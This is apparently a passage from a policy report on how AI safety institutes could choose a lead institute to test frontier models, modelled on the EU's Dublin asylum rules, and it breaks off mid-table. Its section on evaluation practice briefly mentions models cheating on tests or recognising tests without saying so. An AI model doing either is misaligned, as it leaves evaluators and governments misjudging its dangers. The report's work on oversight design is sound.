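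Legal power to compel access is the easiest criterion to prove, because anyone can read the law. A developer can avoid it only by staying out of the market where the law applies. At present this criterion would make the EU's AI Office the lead in every case, yet that office's powers are a weak basis for demanding a model that isn't on sale in the EU yet. Legal power is most useful as a fallback when a developer refuses access to every other institute.

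Institutes should give the most weight to skill in testing for the relevant danger, since the lead's job is to find out what the model can do. Skill is also the hardest criterion to prove, so it could easily end up like Dublin's family criterion, which is at the top of the list but rarely used. Budgets and staff numbers are only rough proxies. The AI Security Institute lists £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of computing facilities, but none of that shows whether it is better than Singapore's institute at finding a particular biological risk. Ranking by skill would also give institutes a reason to exaggerate theirs, and a few strong institutes could end up doing all the work while the others never learned how.

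The institutes could avoid some of these problems if the network published a yearly list of those qualified to lead on cybersecurity, biological risks and loss of control, based on joint exercises and samples of past work. Members would then argue over qualifications once a year, without a release date looming, and could quickly check an institute's skill in a particular case. Agreeing on the list would still be difficult because no government wants its institute left off, and members might agree to list everyone.

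Choosing the country with the most users has some appeal because that country has more at stake. But a new model has no users before its release, and afterward the developer holds the figures. Those figures may omit people who reach the model through another company's app or download its weights. A developer could also change which institute leads by blocking a country. The criterion might also select a country such as India, which has many users but isn't in the network. The location of users may matter more after an incident, when some of them have been harmed.

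Choosing the lead by spare capacity would spread the work out, but only each institute knows how busy it is. An institute could avoid a dull or expensive job by saying it was full, while one that had planned well would be given extra work. Capacity is more useful for choosing between qualified institutes than for deciding which ones qualify.

### A proposed ranking

A workable list could be quite short:

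1. The institute that already leads on the same family of models continues to do so, for a fixed term of perhaps two years.
2. If there is no current lead, the institute of the developer's home state leads, provided that it accepts the duties in writing.
3. If it declines or doesn't answer in time, the lead goes to an institute that the developer has agreed to give the model to. If there are several, the one that ranks highest for the most serious danger leads.
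4. If the developer won't give any institute the model, one with legal power to obtain it leads.
5. For everything else, the lead goes to the next institute on a rota of those qualified for the danger in question, skipping any that are already at an agreed maximum workload.

To lead at any step, an institute would have to be able to get the model in time. It could download an open-weight model after release. The lead's main duties would be to get a second team access by a fixed date and to report the results to the other members. A lead that failed in either duty would lose the role, even in the middle of its term.

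In Dublin, the earlier record tends to settle most cases, and the first step makes use of this tendency. This mostly helps AI testing, because the previous lead can rerun its old tests. It could also entrench a poor lead, so the term is limited. Skill counts only at the third and fifth steps, where an annual list can prove it. The criteria leave out place of first release and number of users because the developer has too much control over both.

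The most controversial choice is probably to put the home state second. It would give CAISI the first claim on almost every major American model, only months after the White House used its position as the home government to keep another institute out. The home government also wants its companies to do well, so it might be slow to publicise bad results. Ranking the access agreement higher would let Britain lead on some American models. But in September the US showed that it could stop a developer from sharing a model, so Britain could probably lead only as long as Washington allowed it. Ranking the home state higher accepts this and gives the US duties in return for the lead. The US might refuse those duties, but the lead would then pass to another institute and the refusal would at least be on record.

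This is a judgement about the politics of 2026, and it could change. If the October reversal holds for a few years and the British institute gets each new model on time, there would be a good case for swapping the second and third steps.

### A US developer with an EU office

Suppose an American company with an office in Dublin is about to release its first frontier model. The office could make Ireland the lead for the company's data protection cases under the GDPR, but it wouldn't affect which AI safety institute leads under the proposed list, because the people with the final say over the release are in the US. CAISI would lead if it accepted the duties, and a second institute, perhaps the British one, would run its own cybersecurity tests.

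If CAISI declined, the third step would give Britain the lead, as long as the developer agreed to provide the model. The EU's AI Office would come in at the fourth step. It could send its demands to the Dublin office, but might still have to wait until after release.

The list works less well in a repeat of September 2026. CAISI might accept the lead, test the model and then, at the White House's request, keep the second team waiting. The other members could give the lead to another institute, but it would face the same obstacle. The AI Office could still examine the model once it was on sale in Europe. Until then, the rule could at most make it clear that only the US had tested the model, so that other governments didn't assume somebody else had checked it.

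### A Chinese open-weight model

China isn't a member of the network, so the home-state step doesn't apply to a new model from a company such as Moonshot or Alibaba. The US framework doesn't help either, because it depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government and leaves out open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese open models.

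Suppose Moonshot hasn't agreed to give any institute the model early. No one needs to compel it to, because everyone can download the model on release day. The case therefore goes to the rota at the fifth step. A lead might be most useful here, since otherwise ten institutes could run the same tests on the same weights, or each could wait for another to do it. The network has already done something similar in its early joint exercises, which used open-weight models and put different members in charge of different parts.

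The drawback is that testing starts only when the weights are public, and by then the developer can't recall them. A first report within days would be more useful to other governments than a thorough one two months later. The institutes could also ask Moonshot for early access, and it might agree if the request came from a country like Singapore.

The choice of institute also affects credibility. Axios reports that the US has considered several ways of restricting Chinese models, including trade blacklists and an official warning against using them. A critical CAISI report on a Chinese model could be accurate and still look like part of that effort. If the rota selects CAISI, the second team should come from a country with less at stake.

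### A model modified by a third party

Suppose a South Korean company takes an American open-weight model, trains it further on hacking tasks, removes most of its refusals and releases the result. The original developer and the South Korean company could both count as "the developer", and they have different home states.

EU guidelines from 2025 treat whoever modifies a model as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. This test suits a regulator that needs to know whom to hold responsible, but it is a poor way to choose a lead institute. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power, and the institute would have to get the figures from the modifier.

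It is simpler to start with the institute that leads on the original model. That institute already has the original's test results and can quickly find out what has changed, so it should lead on the modified version too. If the original has no lead, the modifier counts as the developer, and its home institute, here South Korea's, gets the first offer. The lead should also move to South Korea if the modifier keeps its version closed and will share it only with that institute, because the original lead would then be unable to test it.

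This works only if people can tell where a model came from. Companies that modify an open model often name the original, but one that wanted to avoid scrutiny could rename the model and not disclose its source. If the new weights are public, comparing them with the original's would usually reveal the connection. With a closed version, the institutes might have to rely on the company's word or on similarities between the two models' answers, which are weaker evidence.

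The other problem is that a popular open-weight model can have thousands of modified versions, more than any lead could test. The lead would have to test only the widely used versions that remove safeguards or add a dangerous skill, and leave the rest untested, as they are now.

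## Handing a case to the lead: steps, deadlines and cost

A ranking can identify the lead institute within minutes, but that institute still has to accept the job, get the model and set up its tests before release day. Asylum officials face a similar problem. After they work out which state is responsible for a claim, that state has to agree and the applicant has to get there. Dublin III set a time limit for each step, but the statistics show that cases often stalled anyway.

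### The time limits under Dublin III

Suppose a woman applies for asylum in Germany and her passport contains a Spanish visa. Germany has three months to send Spain a take-charge request. Spain then has two months to answer, and if it accepts, Germany has six months to transfer her to Spain. The table gives the main limits, taken from the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database.

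| Step | Take-charge request | Take-back request | If the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the request | 3 months from the application, or 2 from a fingerprint match | 2 months from a fingerprint match, otherwise 3 from the application | The state where the person has now applied keeps the claim |
| Replying | 2 months | 1 month, or 2 weeks if there is a fingerprint match | Silence counts as acceptance |
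| Transfer | 6 months from acceptance | 6 months from acceptance | The requesting state becomes responsible |

An appeal that suspends the transfer restarts the six-month deadline. The deadline can be extended to a year if the person is in prison, and to 18 months if the person disappears to avoid the transfer.

When a deadline is missed, one state always becomes responsible for the claim, so two authorities can't both ignore an applicant indefinitely. Usually that is the state that was late. The transfer deadline is harsher on the sending state, because Germany would take over the claim even if Spain or the applicant caused the delay.

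The limits add up to 11 months for a take-charge request and 10 for a take-back request. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2016)270* (2016) gives the same figures for how long applicants could wait before anyone began to examine their claims.

Many states answered much faster than the limits required. Jurado, Beirens and colleagues (2016) asked officials across Europe how long they took to answer requests, for the Commission's *Evaluation of the Implementation of the Dublin III Regulation*. Belgium, Estonia, Germany, Liechtenstein and Norway said they answered take-charge requests in about a week. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, France and Ireland used the full two months. France's central Dublin unit had four people to deal with 5,000 incoming requests a year. Some of the answers were estimates, and there was no figure for Italy, which received the most requests.

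Some states let the deadline pass on purpose. Officials in Belgium, Malta, the Netherlands and Switzerland told Jurado and colleagues that not replying to a take-charge request was sometimes more efficient when their state would clearly end up responsible anyway. Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway gave a similar reason for ignoring some take-back requests during busy periods. This spares the silent state some paperwork, but the requesting state has to wait until the deadline for an answer it could have had in the first week.

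Refusals could take even longer to resolve. A state can ask another to reconsider a refusal, and according to NGOs, some requests went back and forth several times, which added months. Dublin III has a formal conciliation procedure for disputes between states, but according to the European Commission, no state had used it by 2016. Officials settled their disagreements informally instead.

### How many requests led to a transfer

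In 2024 the 31 Dublin states sent 170,661 requests and carried out 18,860 transfers, according to AIDA. Transfers equalled 11% of requests and about 11% of the 164,532 decisions on requests. The EU's asylum agency divides its own count of transfers by the number of accepted requests, which gives 18%. None of these rates is based on a single group of people tracked from start to finish, since someone whose case began in 2023 may have moved in 2024.

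The EUAA counted about 18,000 transfers in 2025, compared with 17,000 on the same basis in 2024. Transfers rose from roughly 11% of decisions to 15%, mostly because decisions fell by 24% to 120,000.

Eurostat's *Statistics on countries responsible for asylum applications (Dublin Regulation)* (2025) has lower figures for 2024, because its totals cover only EU states and leave out requests to reconsider a refusal. On that basis, EU states sent 151,346 requests and received 167,438. Part of the gap between requests sent and received probably comes from Switzerland and Norway, which send more requests than they receive. States also differ in whether they count requests or people, and one state may log a request in December that the other logs in January.

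Many of the failures came after a state had accepted responsibility. According to Eurostat, about two-thirds of the decisions in 2024 were acceptances. But AIDA reports 41,128 cases in which the requesting state became responsible because the transfer didn't happen in time, more than twice the number of completed transfers. Officials had prepared a request and waited for the reply, and their own state still had to examine the asylum claim. Germany alone had 17,542 such cases and carried out 5,827 transfers.

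Italy is the clearest example of a state accepting requests but taking few people. In December 2022 it told the other states that it would stop taking transfers, except to reunite unaccompanied children with their families, because its reception system was full. Yet in 2024 it still accepted 85% of the requests it decided, on Eurostat's figures, while only 60 people arrived. About 10,000 of that year's failed transfers were to Italy. Greece accepted 1.8% of requests, so other states could see that they shouldn't wait for it to take people.

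AIDA calls states' continued requests to Italy a "conscious policy choice" to put applicants through procedures that officials know will mostly fail. Whatever the motive, the applicants were left waiting for 6 to 18 months, when the requesting states could have used their discretion to examine the claims straight away.

In 2024 the Dutch Council of State ruled that when the Netherlands becomes responsible because a transfer failed, its officials must continue with the person's original application rather than demand a new one. An AI rule should treat a returned case the same way, so that the next institute starts from the previous one's notes and results.

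### What changed in 2026

The regulation that replaced Dublin III shortens the deadlines. Under its text on EUR-Lex, a state has one month to answer a take-charge request, or two weeks if a fingerprint or visa record supports it. A state that refuses must give substantiated reasons, or it is treated as having accepted.

The state where the person is staying now notifies the other state instead of sending it a take-back request. The other state has two weeks to show that it isn't responsible. Sending the notification late no longer shifts responsibility. Replacing the request with a notification makes sense because the fingerprint database has usually shown which state is responsible by then.

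The new regulation keeps the six-month limit on transfers, and responsibility still shifts when the limit expires. The Commission proposed abolishing these shifts in 2016, partly because they reward applicants who hide until the time is up. But without them, someone whose transfer kept failing might never get a hearing anywhere. The regulation instead extends the limit to three years for people who abscond or physically resist, so they would have to avoid transfer for much longer before responsibility shifts.

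### What the Dublin work cost

The Commission put the direct and indirect cost of Dublin work in 2014 at about €1 billion. States made 84,586 requests that year and refused 33% of them, which leaves about 56,700 acceptances. About a quarter of those led to a transfer. The cost per transfer is then

€1,000,000,000 ÷ (84,586 × 0.67 × 0.25) ≈ €70,000,

for about 14,200 transfers.

This figure is crude, partly because the billion includes indirect costs. The Commission says long procedures, detention and absconding push costs up. "About a quarter" is also vague. If the true share was 22%, each transfer cost about €80,000, and if it was 28%, about €63,000. The money also paid for work on requests that didn't end in a transfer, and the average over all requests is about €11,800. Neither average measures what one more transfer would have cost.

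The Commission also concluded that having no system would cost more. States would have to make ad hoc agreements, as they did before Dublin, and some claims might be left with no national authority responsible for them. The research institute MPI Europe says the system largely fails to achieve its main goals, but agrees that Europe needs some way to allocate claims as long as it has separate asylum systems and open internal borders. The Commission's conclusion is plausible, but nobody can measure what having no system would cost, and the Commission was arguing for keeping the basic design.

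The argument is weaker for AI testing, because AI safety institutes, unlike asylum authorities, can leave a case alone. They now spend very little on choosing a lead, but without a rule, the same developer gets repeated requests and some models go unchecked. A procedure that used up most of the time available before a release would probably be worse than no procedure.

### What a handover between institutes would use up

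There seem to be no published figures for the cost of moving an AI testing case from one institute to another, and perhaps no institute has ever done it. A full handover, in which the new institute takes over the testing as well as the coordination, would need at least these things:

- A new access agreement, because developers sign with each institute separately. CAISI's arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that both companies later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities. An institute starting from nothing would have to agree on confidentiality and liability in a few days.
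- Security clearance for the staff who handle the most sensitive results. This can take months, and one government may not accept another's clearance.
- Secure computing, with enough isolation that the model can't reach the outside world during a cyber test.
- Rebuilt tests. The new team has to connect its software to the developer's system and find out how to get the model to perform well.
- Staff time at both institutes and at the developer, which has to answer the same technical questions again.
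- Delay. Either the release slips, which costs the developer money, or it goes ahead on time after less testing.

The cost of testing depends heavily on the level of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. At the lowest, testers can only send the model questions and read its answers. At the middle level, they can see some of its internal workings, and at the highest, they can examine everything and retrain the model. More access helps testers find dangers they would otherwise miss, but it also means more could leak, so the developer's staff have to set up more safeguards.

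Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing practices from other industries, such as a single liaison at the developer and temporary accounts that expire automatically. Both would make a handover cheaper. Standard terms would too, because the two sides would have less to negotiate each time.

Most of these costs come from moving the testing. The lead's other duties, such as passing on warnings and making sure the work gets done, need little more than a contact list and the case notes. If the British institute has been testing a model for a week and the lead then passes to Japan's, the British team should keep testing and report to the Japanese one. Officials in the Dublin asylum system can't split a case this way, because the asylum seeker and the file have to end up in the same country.

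### How long institutes get before a release

Institutes have often had very little time to test models. According to Anthropic's system cards, the British institute tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days in November 2025 and had three working days for Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026. CAISI had about a week for each. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* compiles these and similar statements. In the longest recent window it lists, METR, a non-profit evaluator, got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three weeks evaluating it. Many developers don't publish these figures, so typical windows may be longer or shorter.

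The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models says that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers, more than six times the three working days for Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, also had early access to Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. A team with only a few days mostly has to run the tests it already has. Charnock and colleagues point out that more time lets evaluators design tests for a particular model, fix faults and run the tests again.

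These examples all predate the American executive order of June 2026, which limits government review to 30 days. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. Ninety days is longer than the 73 days between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

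A release three weeks away leaves 15 working days, five fewer than the EU's figure, even if choosing the lead takes no time.

### A procedure for a release three weeks away

The following draft assumes that the institutes have already agreed on the ranking of criteria used to choose the lead, that they keep a list of existing access agreements, and that the network's coordinator has someone on duty who can apply the ranking. The release is on the Monday after day 15.

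| Working day | What happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer tells the coordinator about the release. The coordinator names a provisional lead, a reserve and a second team. | Any institute that hears of the release passes the notice on the same day. |
| 2 | The provisional lead accepts in writing and asks for access for both teams. | The reserve becomes the provisional lead. |
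| 3 | Other members can object until the end of the day. | The provisional lead is now the lead. |
| 4 | The coordinator settles any objection. | The provisional lead stays. |
| 5 | Both teams have the model. | The reserve takes over if it can get access for both. Otherwise the coordinator tells members which teams are missing. |
| 5–12 | Both teams test, and the lead passes on any severe finding at once. | The second team sends the warning itself. |
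| 13 | The lead sends the developer the full results and members a summary. | The second team sends its own. |
| 14–15 | The developer fixes what it can, and the lead checks the fixes. | The lead tells members what nobody has checked. |

This gives both teams eight working days of testing. A lead that already has an agreement and a secure connection could start on day 2 and have 11 working days.

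#### Starting before the objections are in

Under the Dublin Regulation, no state examines an asylum claim until the states have settled which of them is responsible. The draft instead lets the provisional lead begin work at once, because if another institute replaces it, the new lead can read the results and decide which ones to rely on.

#### Silence

Silence from the other members counts as consent, as it does under the Dublin Regulation. They will often have no view, and a procedure that needed a reply from all ten could stall because one official was away.

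If the institute that the ranking selects does not reply, that must count as a refusal. Dublin III counts silence as acceptance, which in Italy's case resulted in thousands of acceptances and 60 arrivals. A state that stays silent about an asylum claim at least takes on a legal duty, which a court may enforce. An AI safety institute that stayed silent would be the lead in name only, and the others might assume that it was testing the model. The coordinator therefore names the reserve institute on day 1, so that members can object to either institute by the same deadline.

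#### Objections

An objection should give reasons, as a refusal must under the 2026 asylum regulation, and name another institute that is ready to start. Good reasons would be that the coordinator applied the ranking wrongly, or that the provisional lead can't get the model or has no staff who can test for the main danger. An institute's claim that it would do the job better shouldn't be enough. Testing continues while the coordinator decides, just as conciliation between states under the asylum regulation doesn't pause deadlines in individual cases.

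The coordinator shouldn't rule on cases it is involved in. Britain is the coordinator for 2026 and would often be the lead, the reserve or the second team. In those cases, another member would need to apply the ranking and settle objections. A rota of two or three such members would be enough.

#### Developers that stall or change their plans

A developer that preferred the reserve could exploit the day 5 deadline by delaying the provisional lead's access until the lead changed. Some asylum seekers do something similar when they hide until the transfer limit passes. The institutes can't prevent this while access is voluntary, but the coordinator could record why the lead changed, so a developer that did this repeatedly would be easy to spot. The reserve could also refuse to step in until the developer had explained the delay.

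The developer may replace the model during the tests. Apollo received one version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. When this happens, the same institute should keep the lead and decide which tests to repeat. If the developer brings the release forward, the lead sends out the results it has so far.

Some developers will give no notice. The procedure can then start on release day with the public version, but both teams would be testing it with the developer's safeguards in place unless the model was open-weight or the developer helped them.

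Access to the notice needs to be limited, because competitors and investors could profit from knowing the release date. The lead, the reserve and the second team need the full details. The other members could get only the developer's name, the type of model and the deadline for objections, which should be enough for them to check that the coordinator has used the ranking properly.

#### Fitting in the American review

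The procedure fits poorly with the American framework. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the US preview as exclusive and before anyone else has access. If the US government used its full 30 days, a second team from another country would get nothing during these three weeks, and CAISI would miss the day 5 deadline through no fault of its own.

There are two ways around this. The developer could give notice 51 days before the release, which allows 30 days for the US and three weeks for the procedure. Or the US could let the second team in while its own review is running. This wouldn't require a new order, because the current one sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum. The second option is better for developers, which would otherwise have to hold a finished model for another three weeks. It is harder for the White House to accept, at least if it still wants to secure American systems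 before any other government sees the model.

### Assigning once, early and by default

The Dublin record suggests a design rule for handovers, which is to assign each case once, early and by default.

The argument for assigning a case once is that a case that changes hands usually makes work for two offices. The 41,128 failed transfers are the most obvious example, but requests that bounced between states after a refusal also took a lot of work. Assigning early matters because nobody examines the claim during a month spent finding the responsible state, and a testing window of 15 working days has much less room for such a delay.

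The evidence for defaults is more mixed. Treating silence as acceptance stopped states from blocking a case by not replying, and most states told Jurado and colleagues that the time limits were about right. But it also led to meaningless acceptances. A default works only if the institute it selects is able and willing to act, so the draft requires the lead to accept in writing and provides for a reserve.

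A fast default could also entrench the wrong lead. The coordinator has one day to apply the ranking and will probably rely on whatever is easiest to prove, such as the developer's home state or an earlier case. States applying the Dublin asylum rules came to rely on fingerprints and visas over the family criterion in much the same way. Once the chosen institute has the model and has built its tests, it is hard to replace. The members could discover in the second week that the model's main danger is biological, while their lead's main strength is cybersecurity.

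The later the lead is changed, the less time the new institute has for testing. Suppose a full handover takes four working days, which is only a guess, and testing has to end on day 12. If the handover starts on day 3, the new institute can begin on day 7 and has six days to test, but if it starts on day 8, only one day is left. After the first week, even a much better institute would probably achieve less than the one already at work. This is why the deadline for objections is early, and why later changes are allowed only when the lead can't do the job at all.

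The members can limit the damage by applying the default to only one release. Under the proposed ranking, an institute that leads on one model keeps the lead for the whole model family for perhaps two years, so a mistake made in a day could last through several versions. It would be better to start the two-year term only after a short review within a month of the first release, when the members would look at both teams' results and confirm or replace the lead. They could no longer blame a deadline for a poor choice, and they would have better evidence of skill than on day 1.

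For the first release, the members would still have to accept a mediocre lead and rely on the second team to catch what it missed. If the second team proves stronger, they can swap the two before the next version. The swap would take little work, since both teams already have access to the model and working tests.

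## Relying on the lead's results, and stepping in when it fails

A second team gives the institutes a fair chance of catching a lead's mistake before a release. But the network's other eight members won't have tested the model. They have to decide whether to act on what the lead tells them, and having a lead saves work only if they usually act on it.

The Dublin system requires the same kind of reliance. When Germany sends an asylum seeker to Spain, it leaves Spanish officials to examine and decide the claim. The system assumes that every state examines claims to an equal standard, because EU law and human rights treaties bind them all. EU lawyers call this mutual trust. In 2011 two European courts ruled that states can't rely on it blindly.

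### The two rulings of 2011

M.S.S. was an Afghan who had interpreted for foreign air force troops in Kabul and said the Taliban had tried to kill him for it. Greek officials took his fingerprints in December 2008, and two months later he applied for asylum in Belgium. Belgium asked Greece to take charge of the claim, got no answer within two months and treated the silence as acceptance. By then the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, had written to the Belgian minister to recommend that transfers to Greece stop. Belgium still flew him to Athens in June 2009.

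By his account, the Greek authorities locked him in a small space by the airport with 20 other people. After they released him, he lived in a park. He also had little chance of a proper hearing. EIN's *European Court of Human Rights rules returns to Greece violate human rights* (2011), which reprints the court's press release, gives a success rate below 0.1% for first decisions in Greece, compared with an average of 36.2% in five other EU countries with many applicants.

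In *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights found that both countries had broken the ban on inhuman or degrading treatment, Greece by how it treated an asylum seeker and Belgium by sending him there. Belgium argued that Greece had given assurances. The court replied that the Greek letter used stock phrases, contained no guarantee about the man himself, and arrived after Belgium had ordered him to leave. It held that Belgium should have checked how Greece applied its asylum law in practice.

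The Strasbourg court had itself trusted Greece until shortly before. In 2008 it had allowed Britain to send someone there, and three days before M.S.S.'s flight it declined to stop his transfer, telling Greece it was confident the country would meet its obligations. The main change after that was in the evidence, as UNHCR and human rights groups published a series of critical reports.

The second case began with N.S., another Afghan who had reached Britain through Greece, and the Court of Justice of the European Union joined it with the cases of five people in Ireland. Almost 90% of people who entered the EU irregularly in 2010 came through Greece, and Greek officials couldn't cope. In *An asylum seeker may not be transferred to a Member State* (2011), the court explained that EU law doesn't let states conclusively presume that the responsible state respects fundamental rights. A state must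 not transfer someone if it "cannot be unaware" of systemic deficiencies that create a real risk of inhuman or degrading treatment. It then has to look for another responsible state under the remaining criteria, and examine the claim itself if the search would take unreasonably long.

The Luxembourg judges set a high threshold because they reasoned that, if the slightest breach could stop a transfer, the system could no longer quickly settle which country was responsible. Later rulings relaxed this somewhat. In 2017, for example, the same court held that an applicant's serious illness could make a transfer unlawful even if the receiving country's asylum system was sound. The 2026 regulation also lets individual circumstances stop a transfer, according to *Procedural Limbo and Responsibility Evasion in the Dublin System*.

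### What states did when trust broke down

After Italy suspended most transfers of asylum seekers in December 2022, German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what this meant for people whose claims were Italy's responsibility. The court's first answer, in *The unilateral suspension of measures concerning the transfer of asylum seekers* (2024), was that refusing transfers doesn't in itself prove systemic flaws. To find such flaws, a court needs reliable, specific and up-to-date evidence of how a country treats applicants.

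The second ruling, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *A Member State's refusal to take charge of asylum seekers* (2026), was that Italy couldn't escape its responsibilities by announcing that it had suspended them. But the six-month limit on transfers still applied, so responsibility could pass to the requesting state. The European Commission or another state can take Italy to court for breaking the rules. *Procedural Limbo* criticises the failure to bring such cases, which risks legitimising in practice what Italy did.

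Other states kept sending Italy transfer requests that they had little reason to expect would work. According to AIDA, Germany sent 12,841 requests in 2024 and completed three transfers, while Belgium sent 1,536 and completed none. The highest Dutch administrative court had ruled in 2023 that mutual trust no longer applied to Italy because of the suspension, but Dutch officials still made applicants wait six months. Austria continued to detain people for these transfers, and its courts usually annulled the detention orders. Arrivals in Italy fell further in 2025, to a record low, according to the EUAA.

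National courts also disagree about which countries deserve trust. Courts in Luxembourg and Latvia blocked transfers to Hungary because of its asylum procedure, while Austria's Federal Administrative Court allowed them. Two German courts reached opposite conclusions about Hungary in the same year. French courts found systemic deficiencies in Croatia, but Swiss and Slovenian courts didn't. Some of these differences come from the facts of individual cases, since judges are more protective of people who are ill or otherwise vulnerable.

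A state that doesn't trust another can formally keep an asylum claim under either of two clauses. In 2024, states used the clause for systemic failure only 317 times and the sovereignty clause 10,957 times. (AIDA's summary says use of the systemic failure clause fell from 618, but its corrected table gives 272 for 2023, so use rose slightly.) Both 2024 totals are well below the 41,128 transfers that failed that year. AIDA attributes this to states preferring to let applicants wait out the deadline.

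The 317 probably understates how often distrust played a part. The sovereignty clause lets a state keep a claim without accusing anyone, and Belgium has confirmed that it does this when Hungary would be responsible. Nobody can say how common this is, because the EU's statistics don't record which state would otherwise have had the claim. But if governments that share courts and treaties so rarely declare each other's systems deficient, AI safety institutes are unlikely to do it either. They need a way to retest a model within days, without first calling the lead incompetent.

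### What an institute needs to see before it relies on a result

AI safety institutes have less reason than Dublin states to presume that their colleagues do good work, because no common law says how they must test. They also have nobody like M.S.S., who had a lawyer and a right to complain. If a test is bad, another institute will probably have to find out by asking for the evidence:

- The exact model version, since a result for an old version may not hold for a new one.
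- The depth of access, and whether the model's safeguards were on.
- The methods, including the prompts, the tools the model could use and how many attempts it had.
- The raw records of what the model did, which can reveal faults like those in the test machines of July 2025.
- The error rates, meaning how often this kind of test misses a danger or reports one that isn't there.
- Conflicts of interest. The lead's government may want the model to sell well, or want a foreign rival's model to look dangerous.

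The error rates decide how much a clean report is worth. Suppose that one in five new models has some dangerous ability, and that the lead misses it 30% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. All three numbers are illustrative. If the lead reports that a model is safe, the chance that it is dangerous anyway is

0.2 × 0.3 ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 7%.

If the lead misses the danger 60% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 14%. If the lead tested an unrelated version by mistake, the chance stays at 20%.

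Warnings are more reliable under the first set of numbers, because a model the lead calls dangerous is dangerous 78% of the time. Ignoring a true warning would also usually do more harm than acting on a false one. The other members could therefore act on the lead's warnings at once and focus most of their questions on its clean reports.

### How much the network's guidance and software supply

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is the closest thing to a shared standard. Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed this best-practice document in July 2026. The table compares it with the list above. The last column is a guess about what governments and developers would withhold.

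| Needed for reliance | What the document recommends | What may stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Record the version, who served it and the settings | Details of unreleased models |
| Depth of access | Say whether safeguards were on, and why | What the developer showed of the model's internals |
| Methods | Record the settings tried, dropped and finally used | Ways past the safeguards |
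| Raw records | Keep full logs of the model and any automated grader | Questions and answers about weapons and cyberattacks |
| Error rates | Report uncertainty, and check automated graders against people | Results of classified tests |
| Conflicts of interest | Nothing | Terms of access agreements |

Under the more detailed advice, testers should tune their prompts on one set of questions and take the final score from another, because otherwise the prompts may work only on the questions used to tune them. They should look for signs that the model cheated, for instance by finding the answers online. They should also report any sign that it knew it was being tested, though a model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised one.

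An institute that followed all this would have most of the evidence that others need. The document recommends keeping the logs, but it doesn't recommend showing others the evidence or set out how one government should pass the logs to another. That is understandable in general guidance for third-party evaluators, but a network with a lead would need an extra rule for sharing evidence.

The larger gap is in the kinds of test the document covers. It is mainly about automated tests of what a model can do, and it leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, and refers readers elsewhere for most of the special problems of testing AI agents. Much of what a government would want to know about a dangerous model falls into these categories.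 The AI Security Institute says the network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

For shared testing software, the document suggests Britain's Inspect and the Singapore AI Verify Foundation's Moonshot. Both provide a standard way to run tests and log results, so a second institute could rerun the lead's tests without rebuilding them. But neither can show whether the lead tried hard enough to get a good performance out of the model.

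Secrecy also makes the lead's results harder to rely on. The Canadian institute favours "selective disclosure", and the network's document recommends keeping test questions private so that developers don't train on them. Both are reasonable, but the other institutes would have to judge the most important tests without seeing the questions or the full logs.

Other institutes could check the lead's secret test in a few ways. Security-cleared staff from one of them could read the logs at the lead's offices and tell the rest whether the logs support the lead's conclusion. The lead could also run the test on an older public model that other institutes have already examined. If it found much less than they did, its methods would probably be weak, although a good result wouldn't prove that the methods work on a new model. Another institute could also give the lead a few of its own questions to include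 in the test.

### Agreements between two institutes

Two governments that already share secrets can rely on each other's results more easily than ten governments can. Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists regular exchanges on new capabilities and testing methods, and work on compatible security standards. The two governments will send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

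This would cover several of the conditions for reliance, especially access to methods and sensitive findings. But the two governments are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and the announcement doesn't oblige either institute to accept the other's results or to hand over its logs. The institutes could make the arrangement more useful by agreeing, before their first coordinated evaluation, which records they will show each other and how quickly they will answer each other's questions.

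Bilateral agreements also spread slowly, because ten members make 45 pairs and each pair would have to settle its own secrecy terms. Only four of the ten belong to the Five Eyes, so the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore would need other channels for the most sensitive results.

A chain of such agreements could also mislead people. If Canada adopts a British result and Japan adopts it from Canada, Japan may believe that two institutes have tested the model when only one has. Any institute that passes on a result should say who ran the test.

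### A rule for stepping in

A lead can fail to run needed tests even when it acts in good faith. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the British institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July 2026 incident in its cyber evaluations, and could resume most of the work only around 1 October. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 during the pause. Even with early access, the institute probably couldn't have run its riskiest cyber tests on that model, although it did test OpenAI's Astra in the same period.

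A rule for stepping in should therefore distinguish a lead that needs help with one task from a lead that nobody should rely on.

| Problem | Response | The lead's role |
|---|---|---|
| The report leaves something out | Any member can ask, and the lead answers within one working day | Unchanged |
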